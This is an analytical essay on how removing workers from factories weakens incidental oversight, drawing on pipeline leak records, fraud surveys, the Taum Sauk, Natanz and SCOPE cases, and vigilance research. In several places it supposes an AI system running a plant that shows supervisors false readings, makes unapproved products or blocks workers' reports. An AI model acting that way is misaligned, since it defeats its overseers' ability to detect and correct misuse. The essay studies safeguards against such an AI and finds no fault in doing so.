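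The software argument is convincing about which tasks robots will be able to do, but much weaker about how long they can work without anyone coming to fix them. Pouring drinks for an evening under remote control doesn't show that a robot could work shifts for a year. At BMW, the forearm failed most often, where Figure AI had to fit electronics and moving joints into a tight, hot space. Better software might have found the fault sooner, but somebody would still have had to replace the part. Before an AI could run physical work without people, it would need machines that could do such repairs, and none of these trials tested whether machines could.

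Factories can avoid some of these problems by using simpler machines than humanoids, as Drexler argues. An arm bolted to the floor can't fall over and doesn't need a battery. Ben Armstrong, who runs an industrial research centre at MIT, told The New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops.

### Fixers in place of operators

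In these trials, the remaining people mostly load materials, watch remotely or deal with problems. Carscoops reports that carmakers expect robots to create skilled maintenance jobs, while labour representatives expect fewer jobs overall, and both could be right.

Robots can also keep people out of an area before the robots are good enough to replace them. Agility puts its humanoids in safety enclosures because a falling robot could hurt someone, and Amazon's picking arm works in a zone without people. People who used to walk through those areas no longer do.

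A more reliable robot needs fewer visits from the person who fixes it. Suppose a robot handles 5,000 items a day and calls a person each time it fails. At 99% reliability, the person comes 50 times a day. At 99.9%, which Rivière and Denain think some warehouse robots may already reach, the person comes five times a day, and at 99.99%, once every two days. Each of these improvements cuts visits by 90%, even if the firm still employs the same person.

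When repair technicians do come, they may see more than an operator would. They open the machine, read its records and can compare it with others, so they might find tampering that nobody on the line could see. But they go only where something has broken down, so they would not be called to a robot that was making unapproved parts without any trouble. A technician from the robot's maker also might not know what the plant was supposed to produce.

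Neither Figure AI nor Smith and colleagues report whether staff noticed anything they weren't looking for, so there is no direct evidence on how well fixers would detect misuse. A firm could improve their chances of detecting it by having them walk the whole floor every day, even when nothing has broken. But these walks would not improve cycle time or reduce interventions, the two numbers that Hexagon watches most closely.

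## Records of who first notices leaks, faults and fraud

Some industries record who first noticed a problem. US pipeline operators must report this to their regulator, and fraud examiners answer a survey about it every two years. These records are the closest thing to a measurement of incidental oversight, though none comes from a lights-out factory.

### Leaks from pipelines

Since 2010, PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, has asked operators on its release report form how they first learned of the release. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012), a report that Congress had ordered, reviewed 1,337 releases from January 2010 to early July 2012. For liquids such as crude oil and petrol, and for long-distance gas, the table covers only releases on the right-of-way, the strip of land a pipeline runs through. "Software" means either the supervisory system that displays pressures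 and flows or a program that uses such readings to look for leaks. A controller is the person in the control room.

| Who noticed first | Liquids, 165 releases | 28 large liquid releases | Long-distance gas, 141 releases | Local gas distribution, 276 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 14% | 39% | 15% | under 1% |
| Controller | 6% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Local staff and contractors | 23% | 18% | 28% | 18% |
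| Air and ground patrols | 8% | 7% | 9% | 1% |
| Members of the public | 27% | 11% | 27% | 7% |
| Emergency responders | 8% | 18% | 3% | 57% |
| Whoever caused the damage | 7% | 0% | 11% | 12% |
| Tests and other means | 6% | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Software and controllers together were the first to detect only 20% of the liquid releases. Members of the public were first more often than any other group, although they had no duty to look. *Pipeline Leak Detection Techniques* (2009) mentions that people living near a pipeline often monitor it unofficially and tell the operator when something is wrong.

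The form doesn't separate incidental oversight from formal monitoring. A patrol is formal monitoring because the operator sends someone along the line to look for leaks, while a farmer who reports an oily ditch has found it incidentally. Local staff could be doing either. If only the public's reports count as incidental, they account for 27% of the liquid releases. Including all those found by local staff and emergency responders raises the share to 59%, which is surely too high, since some of those staff were checking the line.

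The 57% for emergency responders in local gas distribution is misleading. These pipes run under streets and houses, and suppliers add a smell to the gas. In most cases somebody probably smelled it or saw a fire and called the fire brigade, so the form lists the responder even though a neighbour noticed the leak. Where nobody lives, the added smell doesn't help unless a patrol comes past with a detector, and an empty factory likewise has nobody there to notice a fault.

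Operators reported 197 liquid releases along the right-of-way in all, but 32 reports left the question blank. Two oil-industry associations explained in joint comments on a draft of the study that the form omits the question for minor spills of under five barrels, or 210 gallons (API/AOPL, 2012). Software is poor at finding small leaks, so people probably noticed most of the missing ones. If software and controllers found none of the 32, their share would fall from 20% to 17%.

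Whether instruments detect a leak depends largely on its size. Shaw and colleagues write that monitoring pressure and flow will catch large ruptures at best. A program that compares inflow with outflow can do better, but it can't detect a loss smaller than the error in its meters. For example, a 1% error on a line carrying 10 million gallons a day would hide a leak of 100,000 gallons a day.

The 28 large releases each lost more than 29,230 gallons through the wall or seam of the pipe. Software and controllers were the first to detect 46% of them, compared with 15% of the other 137 releases. The large releases made up about 90% of the liquid lost through pipe walls and seams, so software and controllers did best on the releases that mattered most for the environment. But with only 28 large releases, three cases either way would change the 46% share by more than ten percentage points. The supervisory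 software did not detect the largest spill, which released 843,444 gallons of crude oil.

Pumping stations and tank farms are more like factories than a buried pipe is, but the detailed analysis leaves them out. Operators contained 521 of the 766 liquid releases on their own property. Excluding blank reports, the study's totals for all onshore liquid releases suggest that software detected about 10% of them first, compared with 14% along the right-of-way. This is plausibly because staff at a pumping station are close enough to see a drip.

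These figures are more than fourteen years old, and leak-detection software has probably improved since. The record has also grown, and PHMSA expects about 406 reports a year on liquid pipelines alone. Hutson, in *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, analysed 1,976 incidents on gas transmission and gathering lines from 2010 to 2024. How operators discovered an incident varied with its cause and the type of system, and was linked to how quickly they shut the line down. Comparisons between operators could reverse once Hutson allowed for how each one found its leaks. An operator that looks harder for leaks will report more of them, and can seem less safe than one that misses them.

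### Platforms and "casual observation"

Most of a pipeline runs through places where the operator has no staff. An offshore platform is more like a factory, because a crew lives among the equipment and gas detectors surround it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has kept a database of offshore oil and gas releases since the early 1990s, which distinguishes releases that a detector picked up from those that people saw, heard or smelled. Whether a detector or a person finds a release depends partly on the platform's layout. On an open deck, wind can carry gas away before it reaches a detector, while a technician standing beside the leak hears it hiss.

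The record-keeping category closest to incidental oversight is "casual observation", a detection method in ISO 14224, an international standard for recording equipment failures in the oil and gas industry. The standard's other detection methods include inspection, functional testing and continuous condition monitoring. Casual observation means that somebody happened to notice the fault, mainly by sight, sound or smell. The category is slightly broader than incidental oversight because it also covers what an operator notices on a routine round. A technician in a hurry might also choose it by default.

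The standard defines the categories but leaves the counting to companies, which generally share their failure records only with one another. A firm that plans to remove the workers from a plant could still use its own maintenance system to count the failures found by casual observation, which are the ones for which it would most need new sensors. The count would take little effort, but it would not cover unapproved production because the system records only equipment faults.

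### Fraud and tips

Fraud is a better guide than leaks to detecting a plant that is secretly making something, because people who commit fraud hide what they are doing, while nobody tries to hide a leaking valve from the sensors.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to cheat their employers. The cases come from 143 countries and territories and were investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

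| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| By accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 months |
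| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |
| Other | 5% | not given |

Employees gave 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed about 24% of all the cases (0.43 × 0.55), roughly eight times the share for automated monitoring. Customers gave 21% of tips and suppliers 11%, and both would still deal with a company that had no workers on its factory floor.

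Only some employee tips are incidental oversight. An accountant who questions an invoice may be doing her job, but a driver who wonders why pallets are leaving at night is noticing something outside the job. The "by accident" category undercounts incidental oversight because it leaves out anyone who noticed something by chance and then reported it as a tip.

The share of frauds detected through tips has hardly changed in recent years. It was 42% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022), which covered 2,110 cases, and 43% in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), when employees gave 52% of tips. Tips have been the most common means of detection in every edition since 1996. Even in banking and financial services, where most transactions pass through computers, they accounted for 40% of cases in the latest survey. If better software were replacing human informants, the share should have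 started to fall by now. But a program that blocks a false payment immediately may leave nothing for a fraud examiner to investigate, in which case the survey would not count it.

When automated monitoring did catch a fraud, it did so after a median of seven months, compared with twelve for tips. This may be because programs are faster, or because they catch the simple frauds that their designers expected.

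Much of this fraud would be hard to see from a factory floor. Of 192 manufacturing cases, 41% involved theft of goods or other noncash assets, which a storeman might notice. Corruption was more common, at 61%, and a cleaner would find no trace of a supplier's payment to a purchasing manager. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, although investigators identified these signs after they knew who was guilty. An AI system that misused a plant would not show the signs that people have learned to recognise.

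Frauds also ended sooner in organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel, lasting a median of 11 months compared with 17 months in those without one. The median loss was $100,000 with a channel and $150,000 without. Well-run companies are more likely to have hotlines and probably catch fraud faster for other reasons, so hotlines may account for only part of the difference.

### What it takes to speak up

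Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined much larger frauds, at US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept 216 after removing smaller companies, foreign firms and weak cases. For each case, they read about 800 news reports to find out who had first exposed the fraud. They credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

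In 64 cases the company's own governance revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152 cases, employees revealed the largest share, 17%. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10.5% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, 7%. Employees therefore revealed about 12% of all 216 cases, half the share that ACFE's data imply. One likely reason is that accounts at a large company are falsified in a few offices that most staff never visit.

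Dyck and colleagues give an explanation close to the idea of incidental oversight. Employees come across evidence in the course of normal work, whereas a short seller has to search for it. At Northeast Utilities, an electricity company, an employee trying to maintain safety standards came across misconduct by management. In Dyck and colleagues' statistical model, access to inside information raised a potential informant's chance of revealing a fraud by 15 percentage points. The effect disappeared when they gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because a big enough scandal justifies a journalist's effort to uncover it.

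Employees who knew about a fraud often did not report it. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% alleged that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Employees revealed a larger share of frauds where they were more likely to qualify for a reward. US law gives someone who exposes fraud against the government 15 to 30% of what it recovers, which is especially relevant to health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for other features of the industries, which suggests that employees elsewhere notice a good deal of fraud and keep quiet.

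Formal monitoring can also improve when someone is made responsible for it. In a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues calculated that people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found 35% of cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, and slightly over 50% afterwards. The later version reports that the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% as new standards gave them more responsibility. A company that removes its informal observers might recover some of the loss by giving an inspector a clear duty to look for misuse.

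### How far the shares can be trusted

These percentages cover only problems that were eventually found. Suppose a factory has 100 faults in a year. Sensors find 40, workers find another 30, and nobody finds the rest. The factory's records would show workers finding 43% of the known faults and sensors finding 57%. If the factory then went lights-out and nothing else changed, the records would show sensors finding 100%, because nobody would be there to find the faults that the sensors missed.

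Reporting rules also keep some leaks out of the database. According to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024), operators must report liquid releases of five gallons or more. They generally have to report a gas leak only if it kills someone or puts them in hospital, does at least $122,000 of damage or loses three million cubic feet of gas. The damage threshold was $50,000 in the period Shaw and colleagues studied. A small gas leak that a passer-by smells and a fitter fixes the same day never enters the database. The gas figures therefore probably understate how often people notice leaks, and the change in the threshold makes older and newer figures hard to compare.

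The shares also depend on how many people are nearby. Doubling the staff at a pumping station would raise the proportion of leaks that staff find first, even if the instruments worked as before. A fair comparison would divide discoveries by the hours people spent near the equipment, but the PHMSA form records only who noticed each leak.

The first source to report a leak was also not always essential to detecting it. Supervisory software helped to detect 19 of the 28 large liquid releases but was first in only 11. In some of the others, the control room would probably have learned of the leak soon anyway.

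A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much removing people would delay discovery. Suppose people and instruments can find the same problems, and each has a constant daily chance of finding any one of them. If people come first in a share *s* of cases, removing them multiplies the average time to discovery by 1/(1 − *s*). For liquid pipelines, discovery would take about 2.4 times as long at the upper estimate of 59%, and about 1.4 times as long at the lower estimate of 27%. Losing employees' tips, which begin 24% of fraud cases, would multiply the time by 1.3, so a typical fraud would last about 16 months instead of 12.

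This probably overstates how well the instruments perform. People tend to find the leaks that software detects poorly or not at all, and some of those would otherwise continue until they became large. The fraud estimate has a similar weakness, since an auditor may never examine the part of the business that an employee knew about.

The earlier invented example gave each worker a 0.2% monthly chance of reporting a problem, but ACFE's figures suggest a much lower chance for fraud. If half of all frauds are discovered within 12 months, the chance of discovery is just under 6% a month, and employees' tips account for about 1.4 percentage points of that. In a company of 500 people, this is about 0.003% per person, roughly a seventieth of the invented figure. (About half the organisations in the survey had fewer than 1,000 employees, so 500 is a reasonable size.) At that rate, the 500 employees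 would take six years on average to report a fraud, longer than the nine workers took in the example.

The calculation is crude, and even this rate is too high because it leaves out undiscovered frauds. It still suggests that a large workforce is a much weaker safeguard against concealed wrongdoing than the invented example implied. Most of the 500 probably never come near the fraud, so nearly all of the chance of someone noticing it depends on the few who do. Removing those few would reduce that chance far more than removing everybody else.

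The case for incidental oversight is stronger for leaks and faults, because the person who notices has little reason to keep quiet. A neighbour who smells gas risks nothing by calling the fire brigade, whereas a worker who finds a strange part has to suspect that something is wrong, accept a risk to their job and find somebody to tell. In ACFE's survey, direct supervisors received 32% of the reports made outside formal channels, more than anyone else. In an AI-managed plant, the supervisor may be the system the worker suspects, so the owner would need a reporting channel that the system can't read or block.

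## Three investigated cases of trouble that went unnoticed

Counts of who first noticed a problem do not record what that person understood or what anyone did about it. Investigations of single cases can supply some of this information. In Missouri, a reservoir overflowed while its gauges read low. In Iran, hundreds of centrifuges broke at a uranium plant whose screens showed nothing wrong. In Malaysia, machinists made parts for Libya's secret nuclear programme, reportedly believing they were for the oil and gas industry.

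### The reservoir at Taum Sauk

At the Taum Sauk plant, pumps fill a mountaintop reservoir at night, when the grid has power to spare, and during the day the water runs back down through the same machines to generate electricity. In 2005, operators at another power station, Osage, ran the plant over a microwave link, on instructions from a dispatcher in St. Louis. Staff were on site from 7 a.m. to 6.30 p.m., so most of the pumping took place after they had left. The reservoir had no spillway to carry off extra water, so only its gauges and controls prevented the pumps from overfilling it.

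The fullest account of the Taum Sauk breach is *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by investigators at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant. The trouble began in autumn 2004, when the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks and installed new gauges. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), three engineers appointed by FERC, explain in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* that AmerenUE did not bolt the pipes holding the gauges to the concrete because the bolts would have pierced the liner. Water from the pumps could therefore push the pipes out of line, which lifted the gauges and made them read too low.

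AmerenUE also hung two probes near the top of the wall to stop the pumps if water reached the probes. After some false alarms, an engineer reprogrammed them so that the pumps would stop only if both probes stayed wet for a minute. Somebody also raised both probes above the lowest part of the wall, but Hendron and colleagues never found out why or when.

On the morning of 25 September 2005, as the remains of Hurricane Rita passed over, a worker who had gone up to the reservoir saw waves coming over the wall. He went down to the plant, phoned Osage and told the operator to start the generators to draw the water down. The operator checked with the plant superintendent, and the first generator started at 11.03. The superintendent later guessed that this was about half an hour after the worker saw the water. Throughout that time, the gauges showed about 1,596 feet above sea level, the normal full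 level, and the probes sent no signal. The worker may have been on a routine round, but the operator in Osage could not have seen the overflow on any screen. The water cut gullies up to a foot deep at the base of the wall, and filling them took 79 tons of gravel.

Two days later, on a calm morning, the superintendent and a colleague noticed wet patches on the outside of the wall. They parked beside it, climbed on top of their vehicle and found the water four inches from the top. The gauges again showed 1,596 feet. They stopped using one gauge that disagreed with the others and added 0.4 feet to the average of the remaining two.

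In early October, staff found that the pipes had come loose and bent. They understood this would make the readings too low, so they lowered the last pump's shut-off level by two feet, to 1,594. The writer of an internal email also pointed out that the lower probe should have reacted to the high water on 27 September. The writer offered to lower the probes but thought their height prevented nuisance alarms from waves, and the probes were not moved. By late November AmerenUE had the materials to fix the pipes but could not book a diver, so the repair slipped to spring 2006. Until then, staff would check the water level by eye once a week. According to FERC, the company reported none of this to the regulator.

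On the night of 13 December, the displayed water level stayed flat for about 12 minutes, although both pumps were running and should have raised the water by about two feet. The software recorded these readings but had no alarm for a level that failed to rise. When Hendron and colleagues asked the remote operators whether they had ever seen anything unusual on their graphs, one remembered the level freezing once or twice, and the rest said no. At 5.15 the next morning, the Osage operator stopped the last pump, just before it would have shut off automatically.

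| | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Level on the operator's display at 5.15 a.m. | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic shut-off for the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Lower backup probe | about 1,597.4 |
| Upper backup probe | about 1,597.7 |
| Probable peak of the water | about 1,597.7 |

The wall gave way at about the same moment, and the reservoir emptied in 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the house of a state park superintendent and swept away his family of five, all of whom survived. The Osage operator logged abnormal readings at 5.38 and phoned the plant superintendent at 5.40, but knew only that some readings looked wrong. At 5.41 a motorist called the emergency services about water on the road.

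A night watchman might not have prevented the breach. Hendron and colleagues estimate that water began to spill at about 5.07, eight minutes before the wall failed. In September, it had taken about half an hour after the sighting to get a generator running. Stopping a pump is quicker, but the watchman would still have needed to be near the right part of a wall more than a mile long, in the dark. He would have had a better chance if his job had included reading the level marks painted on the liner. With one pump running, the water rose a foot every 15 minutes, so it must have passed 1,596 feet more than twenty minutes before the breach.

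Somebody could have found the fault a day earlier without being there at night. At 7.20 a.m. on 13 December, with the plant idle, a pressure gauge in the powerhouse showed the reservoir 4.2 feet higher than the reservoir's own gauges did. A clerk or a simple program could have compared the two readings, and anyone who checked the painted marks that morning would have seen the same gap.

People on site at Taum Sauk did well to see the overflow, work out that the gauges were reading low and find out why. The company then relied on a two-foot margin and a weekly check, although the error could grow by two feet in a single night. Missouri's utility regulator later concluded that "crucial information was not shared" within the company, according to Water Power Magazine. The Southeast Missourian's *PSC* reports that the regulator recommended making one official responsible for safety at all the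 company's power plants. AmerenUE's parent company paid a $15 million federal fine in a settlement that did not require it to admit fault, according to Hydropower Reform Coalition's *Taum Sauk P-2277*.

### The centrifuges at Natanz

Natanz is Iran's main plant for enriching uranium. It uses thousands of centrifuges, tall machines that spin faster than sound. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, after further processing, a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects the plant and reports every quarter on how many centrifuges are working.

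Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used those IAEA reports to follow one section of the plant, which had 18 groups of 164 centrifuges. Twelve of the groups were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. When the IAEA reported again in February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

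Iran's centrifuges were fragile, and up to 10% of them broke in an ordinary year. The plant had 8,692 installed at its peak in November 2009, so it would normally have lost up to 870 a year. At that rate, losing 1,000 centrifuges would have taken nearly 14 months, but by most accounts it took six months or less.

The security firm Symantec concluded that sabotage software, later known as Stuxnet, had reached the plant's control system and was feeding it false signals, so the operators, misled by their screens, thought the machines were running normally. Warrick reported this for The Washington Post in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*.

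The staff did notice the broken centrifuges, because they had to carry them out. According to *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an extract from the book *Countdown to Zero Day*, the cause was apparently as much of a mystery to the Iranian technicians in January 2010 as it was to the inspectors. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the journalist David Sanger similarly said that the Iranians fired people and took centrifuges out of service while they tried to find out what was wrong. If so, managers took the problem seriously but blamed the wrong thing, and they may have dismissed some of the people who knew the machines best.

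Their mistake was understandable, because fragile machines break for many ordinary reasons. Even Albright and colleagues, writing after Stuxnet had become public, considered whether this section had simply received badly made centrifuges. The plant's output didn't reveal the problem either. Production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, perhaps because Iran prioritized replacing machines in the groups that were still enriching.

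The IAEA's inspectors saw the damage through cameras at the plant and by examining equipment that had passed through its doors, where the cameras stood. The Federation of American Scientists' *Increased Safeguards at Natanz* explains that such cameras are meant to show whether anyone has moved nuclear material without permission, and may also reveal changes to the piping between centrifuges. The inspectors' discovery was close to incidental oversight, because they noticed a wave of broken machines while checking for something other than sabotage.

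The inspectors counted 900 to 1,000 broken centrifuges, according to two European diplomats who spoke to Warrick, but could not tell why the machines had failed. Iranian officials told them that the machines had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. Albright and colleagues add that Iran never let the inspectors see the plant's control equipment closely enough to identify it. Neither the inspectors, who could see the broken machines, nor the operators, who could see the screens, had a reliable view of both.

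The explanation came from computer security companies, which found the software in the summer of 2010 after a programming error had let it spread beyond the plant, according to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012). Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary and could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the software was looking for. Iranian officials said that they had caught the software early or that it had affected only a limited number of centrifuges. The New York Times' sources, who had taken part in the programme, later confirmed that Natanz was the target, which makes sabotage by far the most likely cause of most of the damage.

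More people at Natanz would probably have made little difference, because the staff already knew that machines were failing. They needed a way to check the machines independently of the control system, such as a separate instrument whose readings they could compare with the screen. An AI system that ran a plant could also show its supervisors false readings. People on the floor would notice if equipment began to break, but they might spend months blaming the supplier or one another.

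### The factory at Shah Alam

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) was a machining company in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. It cut, turned and milled metal parts to order for several industries. Most of what outsiders know about its part in the nuclear trade comes from the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004).

In 2001, B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman based in Dubai, offered SCOPE an order worth about 13 million ringgit (roughly $3.4 million at the time) for what he described as oil and gas components. Tahir was working for A. Q. Khan, the scientist who had built up Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and was secretly selling the technology abroad. Libya had asked Khan for centrifuges in 1997.

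Tahir also supplied a full-time technical consultant, the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner, who started at the factory in April 2002. Tinner chose and installed machines and recommended the aluminium. SCOPE bought 300 tons of it from the Singapore branch of a German firm, and the purchase raised no concern because the metal was not export-controlled. The factory made 14 types of component and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

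The staff did see some odd behaviour. Whenever a component was finished, Tinner took back his drawings and deleted the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff accepted this. One set of delivery papers from August 2002 named one Dubai company as the customer, but the goods went on Tinner's instructions to another, an electrical equipment factory. When he left in October 2003, he took his personnel file and the hard disk from his computer.

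None of these things would be alarming in an ordinary machine shop, where customers protect their designs and freight often goes to an address that isn't on the order. Together they look much worse, but only to someone who knows what happened later.

The trade came to light far from the factory on 4 October 2003, when authorities searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers bound for Libya. The containers held wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo on them. The following month, CIA and MI6 officers visited the Malaysian police, told them about Tahir and asked for help. Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment. If he was telling the truth, an insider did expose the trade, but he was one of the few people at the factory who knew what the parts were for.

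The search may have missed some of the cargo. Tahir told the police that the same ship carried another supplier's goods for Libya's centrifuge workshop, that nobody stopped those goods, and that he sent more equipment two weeks later.

According to Royal Malaysia Police, nuclear specialists at two state agencies could not identify the parts either. From photographs, they found it hard to confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, because similar parts have many other uses. One agency wrote that nobody could identify the device without seeing a large part of the assembly. SCOPE never made the rotating parts, which are the most distinctive and the hardest to produce.

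An attentive worker might have learned a little more from the quantities. The containers held over 25,000 parts of nine types, with exactly 2,208 parts of each of three types. If the factory had made those three types in the same quantities, somebody comparing the job sheets could have guessed that the customer was building 2,208 identical machines, but could not have told whether they were centrifuges or pumps.

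There are good reasons to distrust the claim that nobody suspected anything. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* reported that the prime minister ordered the inquiry and that his son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. The police cleared SCOPE of breaking any law. In Malaysiakini's *Najib hopes report will end claims of Malaysian nuclear tie*, the deputy prime minister welcomed the result and hoped to "put this issue to rest". The specialists also worked for the state, and they might have done better if they had handled the parts themselves. A machinist who had wondered about the parts would have had little to gain by telling the police afterwards. The police account is still plausible, because the cover story was good and SCOPE's parent company did serve the petroleum industry.

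### Seeing an object and knowing its purpose

People on site can miss trouble when the work is divided and its purpose hidden, but even a plain physical sign may not be enough for them to find the cause. Anyone who sees water coming over a dam, as at Taum Sauk, knows that something is wrong. The crates of broken centrifuges at Natanz were also a plain sign, but the damage had too many possible causes, and the technicians could not tell which one was right. Seeing it was still valuable because it gave them a reason to investigate, but it did not show them where to look.

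Even at Taum Sauk, the September sighting only gave AmerenUE 80 days to act. The plant comes closest to allowing a comparison between presence and absence, because its reservoir overflowed once by day with a worker there and once before dawn with nobody there. But storm waves carried the water over in September, while pumping raised it steadily in December, so the worker's presence was not the only difference.

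The second half of the conclusion needs more correction, because work at SCOPE was hardly divided within the factory. About 30 people shared one building where all 14 types of component passed through, and they could easily have told each other everything they had seen. They still would not have found a centrifuge, because the work was divided between companies in several countries. They needed to know who the real customer was, and they could not have learned that by looking at the aluminium.

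SCOPE's work was also so varied that an unusual part was hard to notice. The cleaner in the pump-housing plant could tell that a part didn't belong, but a shop that makes whatever customers order has no usual product to compare it with. The same would be true of a factory full of general-purpose robots that switched products whenever it received new software. Keeping cleaners and fitters there would help with leaks and breakdowns, but would do much less to reveal a product the owners had never approved. The people best placed to question it would be those who handle customers, orders and deliveries. At SCOPE, that means whoever sent the supposed oil and gas parts to an electrical equipment factory.

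These cases cannot show how often people on site notice trouble; the pipeline and fraud records are a better guide to that. Investigators wrote about these cases because something had gone badly wrong. If a worker at another reservoir had noticed high water and got the gauge fixed, nobody would have commissioned a report. The two nuclear cases are also related, since Iran's centrifuges were a version of a design that Khan's network supplied, and governments in both cases had reasons to influence how the events were reported. Neither Natanz nor SCOPE was a lights-out plant, so they show how people on site can fail to recognize trouble, but not what happens when nobody is there.

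SCOPE's staff still made the network's work harder and riskier, even if none of them suspected anything. Tinner spent a year and a half at the factory and kept collecting drawings, deleting files and explaining himself, because 30 people might otherwise have looked too closely. Each precaution carried a small risk, since somebody could have asked why a maker of oil and gas parts was so protective of its drawings. In a lights-out factory, the designs could have gone straight from a computer to the machines, and he would not have needed a cover story for the staff.

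## Experiments on people and AI agents as supervisors

If SCOPE had been a lights-out factory, Tinner would still have had to deceive whoever supervised its machines remotely. A few operators at screens, and increasingly software, monitor such plants. Since the Second World War, psychologists have tested how well people do this job. More recently, researchers have begun to test whether AI agents look out for problems when they work in teams.

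### The tasks that designers could not automate

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then has to watch for faults in the automatic system and take over when it fails.

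To take over, a person needs skills that fade without practice and a sense of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge wrote that operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this sense. Someone who has to act within minutes of an alarm doesn't have time to do so.

Her argument about monitoring applies more directly to lights-out plants. Nobody can watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so the plant needs automatic alarms. Somebody then has to notice when the alarms stop working, and an operator who has seen them work for years won't be checking. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy a number without taking it in.

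Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, although the designers may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge concluded that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task". She was describing controllers that followed fully specified rules, which an engineer could at least read afterwards. A modern AI system's decisions would be even harder to check.

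Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct. The owner of the Connecticut gear company complained that his workers did the same, so replacing them with software may not expose slow faults any sooner.

Bainbridge remarked that people who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they use for the job, but may be poor at noticing changes in other readings. If the same is true on a factory floor, a fitter would mostly notice things connected with fitting, which weakens the case for incidental oversight.

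### Watching for rare signals

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from research that began during the Second World War. British airmen searching for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps.

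*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Many later experiments found the same decline. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, recounts that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to concentrate made no difference.

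The size of the decline varies across the three laboratories whose curves the review reproduces, each with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from roughly 85% to 75%, and in the others from around 70% to a little over 50%. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and a serious fault in a plant might appear once a month. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how well a remote operator would do.

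Psychologists describe a watcher's performance with two measures. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person can tell a signal from the background. The criterion is how sure they need to be before they report one. A stricter criterion reduces both correct reports and false alarms, while a loss of sensitivity reduces only correct reports. The review finds good evidence that people's criterion becomes stricter during a watch, but researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity falls. Some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may come from lapses, when people stop looking at the display.

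People may become stricter because they learn how rare signals are. In a 1978 analysis of 30 published studies, A. Craig found that participants tended to report too many signals at first, then reduced their reports to match the true rate. This adjustment is sensible in an experiment, but in a plant whose screens have shown nothing wrong for a year, it would lead the operator to expect nothing and to explain away the first odd reading.

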